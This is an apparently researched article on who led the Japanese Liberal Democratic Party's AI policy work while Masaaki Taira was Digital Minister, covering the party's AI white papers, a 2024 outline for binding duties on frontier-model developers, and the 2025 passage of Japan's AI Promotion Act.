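# Leadership of the LDP AI Project Team after Masaaki Taira became Digital Minister in 2024

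## The project team and its leaders before October 2024

Masaaki Taira, chair of the AI Project Team of Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), was Minister for Digital Transformation from 1 October 2024 to 21 October 2025. The best-documented party appointment of those months was that of Akihisa Shiozaki, a lawyer and member of parliament, who became leader of a new web3 Working Group. The group took over the party's policy on blockchain services, according to CryptoNewz's *Japan's New Prime Minister Reorganizes Web3, Crypto Policy Units* and a news flash from Coinlive. Neither outlet names Shiozaki as head of the AI team, and there is much less evidence about who led that team while Taira was minister. After leaving the cabinet, Taira returned to the party's AI work as chair of its AI and web3 Subcommittee, according to bitbank's *平将明議員、高市内閣下で引き続きAI・Web3の担当者に*.

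### How an LDP project team works

The LDP has led nearly every Japanese government since 1955, and much of the country's bargaining over policy happens inside the party, before proposals reach parliament. The party's Policy Research Council examines and approves policy proposals. It has standing divisions that roughly match the ministries, and larger units for subjects that cut across them. One of these larger units, the Digital Society Promotion Headquarters, handles digital policy. The cover of the Liberal Democratic Party's *デジタル・ニッポン2023* (2023), the Headquarters' proposal for that year, has the Council's name above the Headquarters' name.

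A project team is smaller and less permanent. The Headquarters sets one up for a single subject, and legislators join it. Officials and outside experts brief them, and after some months the team produces a proposal. The chair presides and speaks for the team, while the secretary-general finds witnesses, arranges meetings and gets the proposal written. The person who had the idea for a team may hold neither post. When the Headquarters started a team on AI and blockchain finance in 2026, BeInCrypto named Taira as its founder, Seiji Kihara as its chair and Hideki Murai as its secretary-general. A news report that someone "led" an LDP team could therefore refer to any of these roles.

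The work follows a yearly calendar. The AI team finished its white papers in April of 2023 and 2024, and the Headquarters issued its broader proposal in May 2023. The government drafts its annual innovation strategy around the same time. The draft AI chapter was on the agenda of the government's expert council on AI, the AI Strategy Council, on 22 May 2024, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *第9回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2024). A party paper finished in April therefore reaches officials while they can still change their text. The paper also needs the Policy Research Council's approval before it counts as the party's position, and that approval does not commit the government. Taira announced the approval of the 2023 papers in a post preserved in nishio's *AI/web3PT proposes to Prime Minister Kishida to formulate a national strategy* (2023), calling them "now LDP policies".

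Bills go through a separate procedure, which political scientists call prior review. Since the early 1960s, LDP cabinets have shown their bills to the party before adopting them, by custom and without any statute requiring it. A ministry takes its draft to the responsible unit of the Policy Research Council, where members question the officials and press for changes. The draft then needs the agreement of the Policy Research Council's senior board, followed by that of the General Council, the party's standing decision-making body. After both have agreed, the cabinet adopts the bill and sends it to parliament, where LDP members normally vote as a bloc.

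Members of a project team can thus influence a law by proposing it early on and by objecting to the draft later. The chair, though, does not run a ministry that could write the bill and cannot veto it alone.

### The founding and the first officers

The Headquarters set up the AI Project Team (in full, the Project Team on the Evolution and Implementation of AIs) on 3 February 2023, with Taira as chair. The team gives that date in a 30 March draft for its first white paper, the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023). *Publishing of a working draft*, a law-firm newsletter by Ochiai and Hirayama (2024), puts the launch in January. The team's list of meetings also begins on 3 February, so the party's date seems more reliable.

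Takuya Hirai, who had been Japan's first digital minister in 2021, headed the Headquarters. Taira, a member of the House of Representatives, was already prominent in the party on crypto assets. He chaired both its web3 and AI project teams, and bitbank credits him with leading the web3 team's push for tax reform. Shiozaki was secretary-general of both teams in July 2023, according to *Akihisa Shiozaki*, WebX's speaker page for a conference that month.

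Shiozaki represented a district in Ehime, in western Japan, and had practised corporate crisis law before entering politics. He worked on the investigation into manipulation of the LIBOR interest rate and represented the former Olympus chief executive who exposed that company's accounting scandal. He had also been a senior policy adviser in the Prime Minister's Office in 2006 and 2007. McCain Institute's *Akihisa Shiozaki*, a later biography, calls him the lead author of the 2023 white paper. That fits the job of a secretary-general, but such biographies usually rely on information from their subjects, and the team named no individual author in its draft. The team thanked a working group of five outside experts for extensive help with the issues and the writing. Its members were Takuya Kudo of the consultancy McKinsey and the lawyers Hiroyuki Sanbe, Jun Okada, Keiji Tonomura and Masaharu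 Koyano, who also served as the group's secretariat.

### The white paper of April 2023

The team held seven hearings in seven weeks. Its witnesses included University of Tokyo AI professor Yutaka Matsuo, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony's research arm, Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary and the chief operating officer of Stability AI. The draft was ready about four months after ChatGPT's release, and the team's central complaint was that Japan had no plan to match it. The government had updated its AI strategy every year from 2019 to 2022 but was preparing no separate strategy for 2023, only a chapter in the general innovation strategy.

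The project team asked for a new national strategy and a single body to direct AI policy. It wanted the state to expand shared computing power for Japanese developers, open public data for training, and start pilot projects in the ministries immediately. One suggested pilot was to have AI draft ministers' answers to questions in parliament.

The team was more cautious about law. Since 2019 Japan had relied on soft law, or guidelines that courts can't enforce, and had left binding rules to the laws for particular sectors, such as medicine and transport. The team saw three kinds of risk that other governments were moving to regulate: harm to human rights, health and safety; threats to national security; and interference in democratic processes. It argued that the risk of keeping a framework wholly unlike the Western ones would eventually exceed the benefit, because AI services cross borders,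 the leading models were mostly Western, and military and other security risks were growing.

The team asked the government to study the rules taking shape in the European Union, the United States and China, and to examine concretely where Japan needed countermeasures, "including legal regulation". In the same draft, it warned that laws alone could not keep up with such a fast-moving technology. The final summary, the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI ホワイトペーパー（要旨）* (2023), kept the point that Japan should rethink its distance from Western regulation.

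Taira's two teams delivered their white papers to Prime Minister Fumio Kishida on 9 May 2023. Two days later the AI Strategy Council met for the first time. The Cabinet Office's *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), the minutes of that meeting, list Matsuo as chair and both Kitano and Okada among the members. Two of the team's witnesses and one of its volunteer lawyers now advised the government directly. The team later treated the new council as a result of its white paper. Two days is too short for the handover to have caused it, and Kishida's office must have been preparing the council already, though the party's text had existed for weeks and could have influenced those preparations. The overlap in people is stronger evidence of a link than the timing.

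### The concept paper of February 2024

By the end of 2023 the case for some binding law had become more specific. On 16 February 2024 five outside experts presented the team with an outline for a "Basic Act on the Promotion of Responsible AI", a working title. *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (roughly, "a draft on legal governance for promoting responsible AI"; Tonomura, Okada and colleagues, 2024), the slides for the outline, lists Tonomura, Okada, Koyano, another lawyer named Hayato Maruta, and Naoto Ikegai, a professor at Hitotsubashi University. Three of the five came from the 2023 working group, and Ikegai had briefed the team on European and American information law two weeks before the presentation. Neither Taira nor Shiozaki is among the named authors, none of whom was a legislator. The five signed as volunteers from the team's working group, and Ochiai and Hirayama accordingly described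 the outline at the time as a private proposal submitted to the team, although press and lawyers' notes have often treated it as the LDP's draft law.

The outline concerned "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and it would have worked in steps:

1. The state designates developers of foundation models above a certain size and with certain purposes. (A foundation model is a large model that others adapt to many tasks.)
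2. Each designated developer takes on seven duties. It tests high-risk systems for safety, internally and through outsiders; shares risk information with government and other companies; protects unreleased model weights against theft; helps third parties find and report flaws; tells users when content comes from AI; publishes what its models can and cannot do; and supports research on social risks.
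3. Companies or industry bodies write the detailed standards, since the statute would state the duties only in general terms.
4. The developer reports regularly on its compliance, either to the state or to a third party such as the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the new public body for evaluating AI safety.
5. The state reviews the reports, hears interested parties, publishes its findings and can demand corrections. After a breach or an incident it can order further reports and inspect premises.
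6. Violations bring surcharges or criminal penalties.

The seven duties follow the first seven of eight voluntary commitments that fifteen companies had made to the US government. The drafters left out the eighth, a promise to build AI for society's greatest challenges. They drew on the EU's AI Act and Japan's existing law on the transparency of digital platforms to divide the rules between statute and industry standards. They left much undecided, including how to measure a model's size, whether developers should have to notify the state themselves, whether the law should cover every model that a service in Japan uses, and how large the fines should be.

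The drafters based their argument for a statute on two scenarios. In one, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima AI Process, the set of international principles Japan sponsored as G7 chair in 2023, offers a powerful model in Japan, and the government has no way to learn how the company built it or how it handles data. In the other, something goes wrong with an American or European model, and its developer deals first with the regulators who can punish it, so the Japanese government learns about the problem later and in less detail. Voluntary cooperation might therefore work well enough in normal times but fail in an emergency. The second scenario seems more persuasive because it applies even to companies that mean to behave well. It is harder to say how much a statute would have raised Japan's priority for these developers, and the drafters offered no estimate.

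### The white paper of April 2024

The team published its second white paper on 11 April 2024, after holding 33 more meetings and speaking with over 80 experts, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The Liberal Democratic Party's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024) set the goal of making Japan "the world's most AI-friendly country". In it, the team called its first paper the "big bang" of Japanese AI and counted most of the earlier recommendations as achieved. The team also claimed AISI as a success, since the government had founded it along the lines of the team's urgent proposal of December 2023. Britain and the United States had announced AI safety institutes the month before that proposal, so the idea was not the team's own, although the party may well have sped up AISI's creation.

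In 2024 the team wanted Japan to rely first on soft law, under which companies voluntarily follow the government's AI guidelines, assess their own risks and keep reducing them. Hard law, meaning binding statute, would be kept to the necessary minimum and used only where the risk is very large. The team reasoned that rigid rules would always lag behind a technology that changes so quickly. It did not think rules and innovation conflict, since people use and build AI more readily when they think it is safe.

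In 2023 the team had asked for a study of where law might be needed. In 2024 it went further and asked the government to create a minimum legal framework for AI models of extremely high risk, "based on the thinking" of the February outline, among other things. It reprinted the outline as an annex but did not adopt the seven duties or the penalties as party demands. In its next recommendation, it told the government to examine thoroughly which models and duties the law should cover, in light of developments abroad. For medicine, finance and self-driving cars, it asked only for a review of whether existing sector laws needed changing. The 2024 paper could be read as pointing to either a licensing-style regime for large developers or something far milder.

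The government took up the question within weeks. In a paper on AI rules that the AI Strategy Council discussed on 22 May 2024, the Cabinet Office listed developers of high-impact, high-risk AI first among the groups for which it considered specific rules. Okada was involved again, as a council member. The party's outline was one likely source for that category, but the EU and the United States were also focusing on these developers, and officials had read their texts too.

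According to Ochiai and Hirayama, Taira still led the team in February 2024. It is doubtful that Shiozaki was still its secretary-general. At some point he became parliamentary vice-minister of health, a junior government office, and LDP members who enter government normally give up party posts of this kind. The McCain Institute mentions the office but gives no dates. His July 2023 WebX biography lists his party posts but no past or present government office, which suggests that his term began later, most likely with Kishida's government reshuffle in September 2023. If so, Shiozaki had left the team's second-ranking post months before the concept paper and the 2024 white paper, and the case for his influence on the party's AI policy before Taira's promotion rests on the first white paper.

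## Who led the party's AI work while Taira was minister

No source found so far names who chaired the AI Project Team between October 2024 and October 2025. Press reports on the party's digital groups in late 2024, the government's notice of the party's 2025 digital proposal, and the speaker biographies of the politicians involved all omit the name. An officer list for the Digital Society Promotion Headquarters from that year would probably settle the question, but none has turned up. Shiozaki is the obvious candidate, but the evidence for him is weaker than it first looks.

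### The chair's post

Taira almost certainly gave up the chair when he joined the cabinet, as LDP members normally do. TEAMZ's *Masaaki Taira*, a conference profile from before his appointment, lists him as chair of the party's AI and fusion energy teams and as secretary-general of its headquarters for "New Capitalism", Kishida's economic programme. The party therefore probably had several posts to fill at once.

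The AI Project Team may also have no longer existed while Taira was minister. The last paper known to carry its name is the Liberal Democratic Party's white paper of 11 April 2024. By 19 December 2025 the party was making its AI proposals through the AI and web3 Subcommittee, which that day issued the Liberal Democratic Party's *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025), a call to strengthen AISI. The subcommittee took over AI at some point in those twenty months. If it did so in autumn 2024, when the party was already reorganising its web3 work, a subcommittee chair led the AI work while Taira was minister. If it did so only after Taira's return, the project team either had a second chair or was inactive for a year. No 2025 white paper from the team is known, which is equally consistent with an inactive year and an early merger.

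There is better evidence about who led the Headquarters, one level above the project team. Takuya Hirai, its head in 2023, still held that post at some point after Taira became minister. TEAMZ's undated profile of Hirai, *平井 卓也*, names him as head and credits him with nine consecutive election wins starting in 2000. He won his ninth at the general election of 27 October 2024, so the profile must be later. He most likely held the post throughout Taira's time as minister, though the profile could date from after Taira left the cabinet. That would make Hirai the senior politician responsible for the party's AI proposals in 2024 and 2025, whoever ran the meetings.

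### From web3 project team to working group

The party's web3 work began about a year before its AI work. Taira became chair of a Headquarters team on NFTs (blockchain tokens that record ownership of a digital item) on 26 January 2022, according to TEAMZ, and published a white paper on them that March. That team grew into the web3 Project Team. Taira and Shiozaki had run both this team and the AI team, so the two are easy to confuse in news reports.

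On 27 November 2024, eight weeks after joining the cabinet, Taira announced that the party had dissolved the web3 Project Team and that a new unit in the Headquarters, led by Shiozaki, would replace it. The most detailed English account is Blockhead's *Japan Reshapes Web3 and Cryptocurrency Policy Unit for Strategic Growth*, which relays a report by the Chinese outlet PANews. Blockhead overstated the change by presenting it as a reorganisation of the country's policy framework for crypto assets, since the team was a party body with no power over taxes or licences. Although he was now a minister, Taira announced the change to the party's internal groups himself, so he had evidently stayed close to the work he had handed over.

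According to Blockhead, the change was meant to fit the priorities of the new prime minister, Shigeru Ishiba, who wanted to use blockchain in tourism and regional development. It was also meant to fix "operational inefficiencies" in the old arrangement, though Blockhead gave no examples of these. The outlet said the responsibilities of the revamped Headquarters were still unclear. The reorganisation could therefore have affected the AI team too, but the article did not mention that team.

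The new unit was the web3 Working Group. Like the old team, it belonged to the Headquarters. Its leader, Shiozaki, had been the old team's secretary-general, and he spoke of continuing the reforms that the project team had pursued since 2022. Coinlive, relaying CoinDesk Japan, reported that outside experts from the old team would stay on as advisers, but did not name them.

There is no comparable report about the AI team's advisers, which matters because the team had relied heavily on outside lawyers. If those lawyers kept working with the party after October 2024, much of the team's expertise would have survived a change of chair, or even the end of the team.

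The working group's known business concerns finance. Coinlive announced that the Headquarters and the party's financial research group would meet jointly on "the 19th", probably 19 December 2024, the first such date after Taira's announcement. Japan's financial regulator, the Financial Services Agency, was to brief the members on crypto transactions, and a private organisation was to brief them on the industry's security. The party had also prepared emergency recommendations.

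Shiozaki later published an account of the group's second study session, which bitbank summarised in *自民党の第2回web3ワーキンググループ勉強会の内容が公表される*. The session dealt with tokens that people buy as investments or that give holders a say in running a project, rather than with AI. Japan regulated crypto assets mainly under its Payment Services Act, and participants argued that this no longer matched how people used such tokens. They discussed moving the rules to the Financial Instruments and Exchange Act, which governs securities, and keeping them consistent with rules abroad.

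### Shiozaki's part in AI policy

Shiozaki's leadership of the web3 Working Group is well supported. Taira announced it, and Coinlive quoted Shiozaki under that title. Both men had an interest in presenting the change favourably, but they are the best available sources on who held the post.

The idea that he also took over the AI team is an inference from 2023, when WebX listed him as secretary-general of both teams. If the party promoted him to lead the web3 work, it might have done the same with AI. But he had probably left the AI post when he entered government, more than a year before the reorganisation. He was also a natural choice to lead a group on crypto policy, whatever the party decided about AI. Blockhead credited him with pressing for separate taxation of crypto gains, which the party's 2024 web3 white paper recommended. Japan taxed individuals' crypto gains together with their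 other income at progressive rates, while it taxed gains on shares at a flat rate of about 20 percent, and the industry wanted the same treatment for crypto.

Crypto outlets had little reason to mention an AI appointment, so its absence from their reports is weak evidence that he didn't chair the AI team. The biography published by the McCain Institute, an American policy institute, seems like a better test because it discusses his AI work at length and doesn't mention that he chaired the team. But it also leaves out the web3 Working Group, which he certainly led, so its omissions can't show that he did not hold a post.

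In the same biography, the McCain Institute makes the largest claims for his influence. It credits him with a "central role" in both the Hiroshima AI Process of 2023 and the AI Promotion Act of 2025, but doesn't describe what he did in either. A party team's secretary-general had no formal seat in the G7 talks, so if he played a part there, it was probably as an adviser or advocate. The claim about the Act is harder to assess because a member of parliament can help a bill in many ways, such as pressing for changes during the party's review or questioning ministers in committee.

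The McCain Institute's biography calls him a vice chairman for "Parliamentary Countermeasures", a literal translation of the name of the LDP's Diet Affairs Committee, which negotiates with other parties over when parliament debates and votes on bills. If he already held that post in the spring of 2025, he could have helped advance the AI bill without any position in the AI team. But the biography is undated and mentions the Act, so it shows only that he held the post at some time after the Act existed. Parliament's minutes record who spoke in each committee, so they would be better evidence of his part in the bill than any biography.

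The most independent evidence of Shiozaki's standing is a trade press article, *Japan not seeking domestic AI replacement of US foundation models* (Kwaak, 2026), which introduced him as a prominent lawmaker and "architect" of the LDP's AI policy. It appeared in MLex, a regulatory news service for lawyers and companies, whose reporters have no obvious reason to flatter him. But a label in the opening line of a news story is weak evidence of who designed a policy, and reporters often take such labels from a speaker's official biography. The article also dates from 15 January 2026, almost three months after Taira had left the cabinet. It supports the view that Shiozaki was an important voice on AI by then, but his work on the 2023 white paper could explain that on its own.

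Kwaak reported Shiozaki as saying that Japan was working towards local models, trained for specific uses, that would complement foreign ones within a framework of regulation. He said it was not trying to compete directly with American general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. This is close to the position in the party's earlier papers, which supported Japanese developers while accepting that the leading models were mostly Western. No comparable statement by Shiozaki on AI has turned up from Taira's year as minister.

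### Digital Nippon 2025

The party made at least one proposal on AI that year. On 20 May 2025, members of the Headquarters met Taira, who had previously run the party's AI team, and gave him "Digital Nippon 2025", their report on the future of Japan's digital policy. The Digital Agency, which Taira headed as minister, published the official notice of the meeting, *We received a proposal on "Digital Nippon 2025"* (2025).

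According to the notice, the Headquarters asked the agency to return to its founding principles and promote digitalisation across society, including data strategy, "AI implementation" and training people in digital skills. The English notice is a machine translation with at least one obvious error, a call to "promote the Digital Agency of society as a whole". It seems to have swapped "Digital Agency" and "digitalisation". If so, the slogan "digitalisation 2.0" was probably "Digital Agency 2.0" in the original, which would mean the party wanted to relaunch the agency itself, with the spread of AI as one of its tasks.

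"AI implementation" most naturally means getting AI into use, and the notice does not mention the legal framework for very high-risk models that the party had requested in 2024. This omission does not show that the party had dropped the idea, because the Digital Agency was summarising requests addressed to it, and the Cabinet Office was in charge of AI legislation. Parliament was also in its last days of considering the AI bill, so it was too late for a party report to change the government's draft, although the report could still influence how ministries used AI afterwards.

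The Digital Agency did not name the person who presented the report. It mentioned only the Headquarters and LDP members, who were photographed with Taira and agency staff. Hirai, Japan's first digital minister, would normally have led such a delegation as head of the Headquarters. If he did, he was asking Taira to return the agency to its founding principles of 2021.

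## Taira's cabinet role and the passage of the AI Promotion Act

Members of the Digital Society Promotion Headquarters brought Taira "Digital Nippon 2025" on 20 May 2025, eight days before the AI bill became law. Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for science and technology policy, was in charge of the bill, and Taira's formal role was to cooperate with him.

### Taira's portfolios and Kiuchi's bill

The Prime Minister's Office of Japan's online profile, *TAIRA Masaaki*, lists five portfolios for Taira in Ishiba's first cabinet: digital transformation, administrative reform, the national civil service system, cybersecurity and regulatory reform. He gained a sixth, digital administrative and fiscal reform, when Ishiba formed his second cabinet in November 2024. His portfolios did not include AI or science policy. The Cabinet Office was responsible for AI legislation, and its science, technology and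 innovation secretariat prepared the bill.

Ishiba set out the ministers' roles on 26 December 2024, at a joint meeting of the AI Strategy Council and its study group on AI regulation. He wanted Kiuchi to lead the work of getting a new bill to parliament soon, with Taira and other ministers cooperating, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024). After the bill passed, he also gave Kiuchi the lead role in implementing it.

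Kiuchi also answered for the government in parliament. *JCP Shiokawa calls for banning military use of AI* (2025), an article in the Japanese Communist Party's English-language Japan Press Weekly, describes an exchange in the lower house's Cabinet Committee. Tetsuya Shiokawa, a Communist member, demanded a ban on AI in deadly weapons, and Kiuchi replied that the government had no intention of developing fully autonomous ones. The article covers only one member's questions, so other ministers may have spoken at other times. No answer by Taira on the AI bill has turned up, but the full committee minutes would show whether he gave one.

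### From study group to bill

The government had set up the study group in July 2024, while Kishida was still prime minister. Matsuo chaired it as well as the AI Strategy Council, and the head of AISI was his deputy. Three of the five drafters of the February 2024 outline for a law on frontier models belonged to these bodies. Tonomura and Ikegai were in the study group, and Okada sat on the Council. The three had proposed binding duties for developers, but the two bodies endorsed a law without such duties. Nobody objected when Matsuo asked for approval, though it is unclear whether any of the three had argued for the duties, because the minutes of the joint meetings don't attribute members' remarks by name.

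The preference for a lighter law predates Taira's appointment. Japan Up Close (2024) reported that at the start of August 2024 Kishida affirmed that any new legislation would be friendly to innovation and business and able to adapt as the technology changed. In a Cabinet Office briefing in November 2024, officials presented a provisional title and structure to the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which checks government bills for legal soundness. The law would promote AI research and use, with basic principles, a national strategy and a headquarters to carry it out. The table of contents had no chapter on penalties or on developers of large models.

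The public first saw the policy behind this bill about a month later, when the Council and the study group released their draft interim report after the December meeting, where Matsuo had summarised it. Under the draft, existing laws would continue to cover AI in fields such as medical devices and self-driving cars. For the remaining risks, including those of large general-purpose models, the state would write guidelines based on the Hiroshima AI Process, encourage companies to follow them, investigate malicious cases and track what the main developers were doing.

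The consultation ran from 27 December to 23 January and drew 4,557 comments. About 2,000 individuals sent more than 4,000 of them, mostly about disinformation and regulation, while 38 companies and organisations sent 340. Many of the organisations wanted to avoid excessive government investigations and outside certification. Officials made several additions, including a passage on retraining workers, but told the members that the substance had not changed, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes of the 4 February 2025 meeting, *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025). The members adopted the final interim report that evening in a half-hour meeting, and Kiuchi promised to aim for a bill in the current session of parliament.

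The cabinet approved the bill and submitted it on 28 February. Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer who had served on the study group, gives that date in *AI新法を読み解く* (2025), a newsletter explaining the bill.

### The votes in parliament

The governing coalition of the LDP and Komeito had lost its lower-house majority in October 2024, so it needed opposition votes to pass the bill. On 21 March 2025, Hiroki Habuka, a research professor at Kyoto University and former economy ministry official, said that no opposition party had objected to the bill, but that he wasn't sure it would pass in that session and that a decision might take until the end of the year. He was speaking at an event of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American policy institute, which published the transcript as *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka* (2025). Parliament took three months to pass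 the bill.

Sources differ on when the lower house's Cabinet Committee approved the bill. Japan Press Weekly gives 18 April, but a government copy of the committee's supplementary resolution, which committees normally adopt immediately after voting on a bill, has 24 April in its heading. The earlier date is much more likely to be right, because the weekly's article is dated 20 April and describes the vote as already over. The later date is probably that of the full lower house's vote, put on the committee's resolution by mistake. The full house must have voted by mid-May, since the upper house held a plenary session on the bill on 16 May.

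In the lower-house committee, the LDP, Komeito and two opposition parties, the Constitutional Democratic Party and Nippon Ishin no Kai (the Japan Innovation Party), voted for the bill. The Communists and Reiwa Shinsengumi, a small left-wing party, voted against it. The upper house's Cabinet Committee adopted its own resolution on 27 May, and the full upper house passed the bill the next day. The same four parties and the Democratic Party for the People supported it there, according to The Japan News' *Japan's House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill* (2025). A Jiji Press report, published by Tuoi Tre News as *Japan enacts bill on AI development, risks* (2025), also describes a majority that included the largest opposition parties. Neither report lists the upper-house opponents.

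The Constitutional Democratic Party, the largest opposition party, complained in its review of the parliamentary year, *国会レポート2025* (2025), that the bill did not set out the principle of human-centred AI or measures against deepfake pornography, including images of children. It put these points into a supplementary resolution, which tells the government how parliament wants a law applied but has no legal force, and voted for the bill. The party won changes to ten government bills in the same session, so its decision to settle for a resolution on AI suggests that the bill was never in serious danger.

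The lower-house committee's resolution has 15 points and the upper-house committee's has 20. The law has no penalties, but both committees asked the government to consider effective measures against businesses that ignored its guidance. They also asked it to consider regulation in proportion to risk if new dangers appeared that existing laws and guidelines could not handle, and called for research on alignment, or making AI systems act in line with human values and aims. The upper house added points on jobs and on the power use of data centres, and extended the point about uncooperative businesses to foreign companies.

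Most of the Act took effect on 4 June, the day it was promulgated. The chapters on the national AI plan and the new headquarters took effect on 1 September, and Kiuchi became the first minister in charge of AI strategy, as The Science News reported in *AI Strategic Headquarters launched with Minoru Kiuchi in charge* (2025).

### What Taira did during the year

Taira contributed a written statement to the December meeting. He recalled the LDP AI Project Team's aim of making Japan the world's most AI-friendly country and wrote that policy had to combine innovation with managing risk. Most of the statement was about government use of AI. The Digital Agency was building a prototype analysis tool with the National Police Agency, had held a hackathon to find ways for AI to help officials, and planned guidelines on how ministries should buy and use AI.

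Taira and Kiuchi were the only full ministers to speak in person on 4 February. The other ministries sent deputies, who submitted written remarks. Taira told the members that Japan had been working towards becoming "the world's most AI-friendly country" by minimising risks and maximising benefits, and that this basic stance would not change. He said that, as minister for administrative reform and the civil service, he was seeing problems that the government could no longer solve without digital tools and AI. The minutes record no comment from him on what the bill should contain.

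The slogan nevertheless became associated with the bill. *Japan's light-touch regulatory plans back 'most AI-friendly nation' ambitions* (Sakamaki, 2025), an MLex report published the day before the bill reached parliament, attributed the goal to Taira. Ishiba and Kiuchi spoke similarly of making Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI. But the party had adopted the goal in April 2024, so its use in 2025 is weak evidence of what Taira achieved as minister.

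Taira had more direct control over AI within the government. On 7 May 2025 the Digital Agency gave all its staff access to generative AI in a secure test environment, which it planned to extend to other ministries after seeing which tasks benefited. On 27 May it issued the guidelines on buying and using generative AI that he had promised in December. Taira did not attend the AI Strategy Council's meeting on 2 June, but his deputy Yasushi Hosaka described both steps in a written statement for it, according to the Cabinet Office's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025). Hosaka connected the guidelines to the new Act, under which the state is to promote the active use of AI in its own offices. But the agency had planned the guidelines before the bill was in parliament, and could have issued them without the Act.

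Taira's main legislative task in the same session was probably the government's two bills on active cyber defence, which belonged to his cybersecurity portfolio, rather than the AI bill. According to the government's outline, infrastructure operators would have to report incidents, and the state could collect communications data, in some cases without an agreement with the operator. The wider programme also included entering and disabling attackers' servers. The plans affected the constitutional protection of private communications, and the Constitutional Democrats voted for the bills only after winning amendments on that protection and on parliament's oversight. Parliament enacted them in May 2025. A 2026 LDP cybersecurity proposal, available on Taira's website, describes the legislation as led by the party. None of these documents names the minister who took the bills through parliament,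 so the attribution to Taira rests on his portfolio. If this is right, he was working on a more contentious law for much of the time that Kiuchi was defending the AI bill.

### The Act's provisions

The AI Promotion Act has 28 articles and mainly organises the government's work on AI. It creates an AI Strategic Headquarters in the cabinet, headed by the prime minister, with the chief cabinet secretary and the AI strategy minister as deputies. All other ministers are members, so Taira belonged to it for his last seven weeks in office. The headquarters drafts a basic plan for AI, which the cabinet then adopts. The Act also tasks the state with supporting research, sharing computing facilities and datasets, training specialists and writing guidelines in line with international norms.

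Two articles matter most for companies. Under Article 16, the government gathers information on AI, analyses cases in which misuse has harmed people's rights, and gives businesses guidance or advice based on its findings. Article 7 requires businesses that use AI or offer AI products to cooperate with government measures. Kyodo News' *Japan's 1st law to promote safe AI use, development enacted* (2025) reported that the government could require companies to help with investigations, but the Act has no penalty for companies that refuse.

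Publicly naming companies might have some of the effect of a penalty. The Japan News reported that the government could disclose the names of companies that used generative AI unscrupulously, but the Act has no explicit provision for this. Fukuoka thought it conceivable that the state could name them under Article 16 to protect the public. This reading is more cautious and seems closer to the Act's wording.

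Fukuoka also defended the lack of penalties. He compared the Act to Japan's "basic laws", which set out principles and government responsibilities for a whole policy field and leave detailed rules to other statutes. Drug and medical device law can deal with AI in health care, and vehicle law with AI in cars, and each can weigh the interests in its field better than one general law. Sector laws work less well for general-purpose models, the subject of the February 2024 outline, because these models belong to no single sector.

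At the June meeting, one member of the AI Strategy Council argued that the lack of penalties was an advantage. The member said that regulators with strong powers often hesitate to use them in unclear cases, and that officials and companies could both raise problems earlier without the threat of punishment. This is plausible for companies that want good relations with the Japanese government, but it does not address the 2024 drafters' worry about how foreign developers would behave in an emergency.

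The Act keeps the government's interest in gathering information and the link to international principles from that outline, but leaves out the binding duties on large developers and the means of enforcing them. It includes little of the legal framework for very high-risk models that the party requested in 2024. It does meet the main requests of the party's first white paper, from 2023, such as a national strategy and a single body to direct AI policy.

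### Why the binding duties disappeared

Habuka gave the fullest explanation in CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, published in February 2025, shortly before the bill reached parliament. He wrote that in early 2024 the party's concept paper and a Cabinet Office paper had both pointed towards new rules for large foundation models. In the interim report, the government's experts rejected regulating only these models and said any future rules should depend on actual risk rather than a model's size. Habuka attributed the change to the complexity of AI risks and the difficulty of judging whether advanced models are safe, to deregulation in the United States under Donald Trump, and to the LDP's loss of its majority, which made ambitious laws harder to pass.

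The dates fit some of these reasons better than others. Trump repealed Joe Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, at least seven weeks after Japanese officials had presented the structure of their bill. His election in early November and his promise to repeal the order could have influenced them, but the repeal could at most have confirmed their choice. The LDP's election defeat came early enough to affect the bill. But the Constitutional Democrats thought the bill did too little about risk, and both committees wanted the government to consider firmer measures, so several opposition parties might well have accepted a stricter law. The coalition may still have avoided one because detailed duties would have meant longer negotiations.

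That leaves the difficulty of assessing the risks and Japan's long preference for guidelines and sector laws. At the March event, Habuka put more weight on this preference. He called the party's 2024 paper and the Cabinet Office paper that followed it "the kind of exception", probably a response to what the EU and the United States were doing at the time. He also mentioned the interim report's argument that Japanese companies follow rules so strictly that new regulation could discourage them from using AI at all.

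Habuka knows the subject well but is also involved in it. At the economy ministry he wrote papers that became a foundation of Japan's flexible approach to digital regulation, and he represents an association of nearly 100 companies that makes recommendations on AI governance. He therefore has reason to see the lighter law as a return to normal. But Kishida's remarks of August 2024 support his view, because they show that the government was already promising a business-friendly law before the American election, the Japanese election and Taira's appointment.

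The government's own case for the bill could have supported a stricter law. In its one-page outline, the Cabinet Office cited surveys in which 77 percent of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation and only 13 percent thought existing rules made it safe to use. It also noted that private AI investment in Japan was about $0.7 billion in 2023, compared with $67.2 billion in the United States, and that only 9 percent of individuals in Japan used generative AI. Officials responded mainly to the low investment and use, and hoped that guidelines and investigations would reassure people enough to use AI more.

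### Whether Taira's presence made a difference

Taira arguably helped the bill pass. He knew the subject better than most ministers, and Ishiba named him among the people who should work on the bill. He had also chaired the party team that asked for a law on very high-risk models. If he had publicly objected that the bill fell short of this request, LDP members could have used the party's own white paper against it during prior review. Instead, he presented the government's course as a continuation of the party's policy. As a minister, he could also raise concerns privately with Kiuchi or in cabinet, and those conversations would not appear in the council's minutes.

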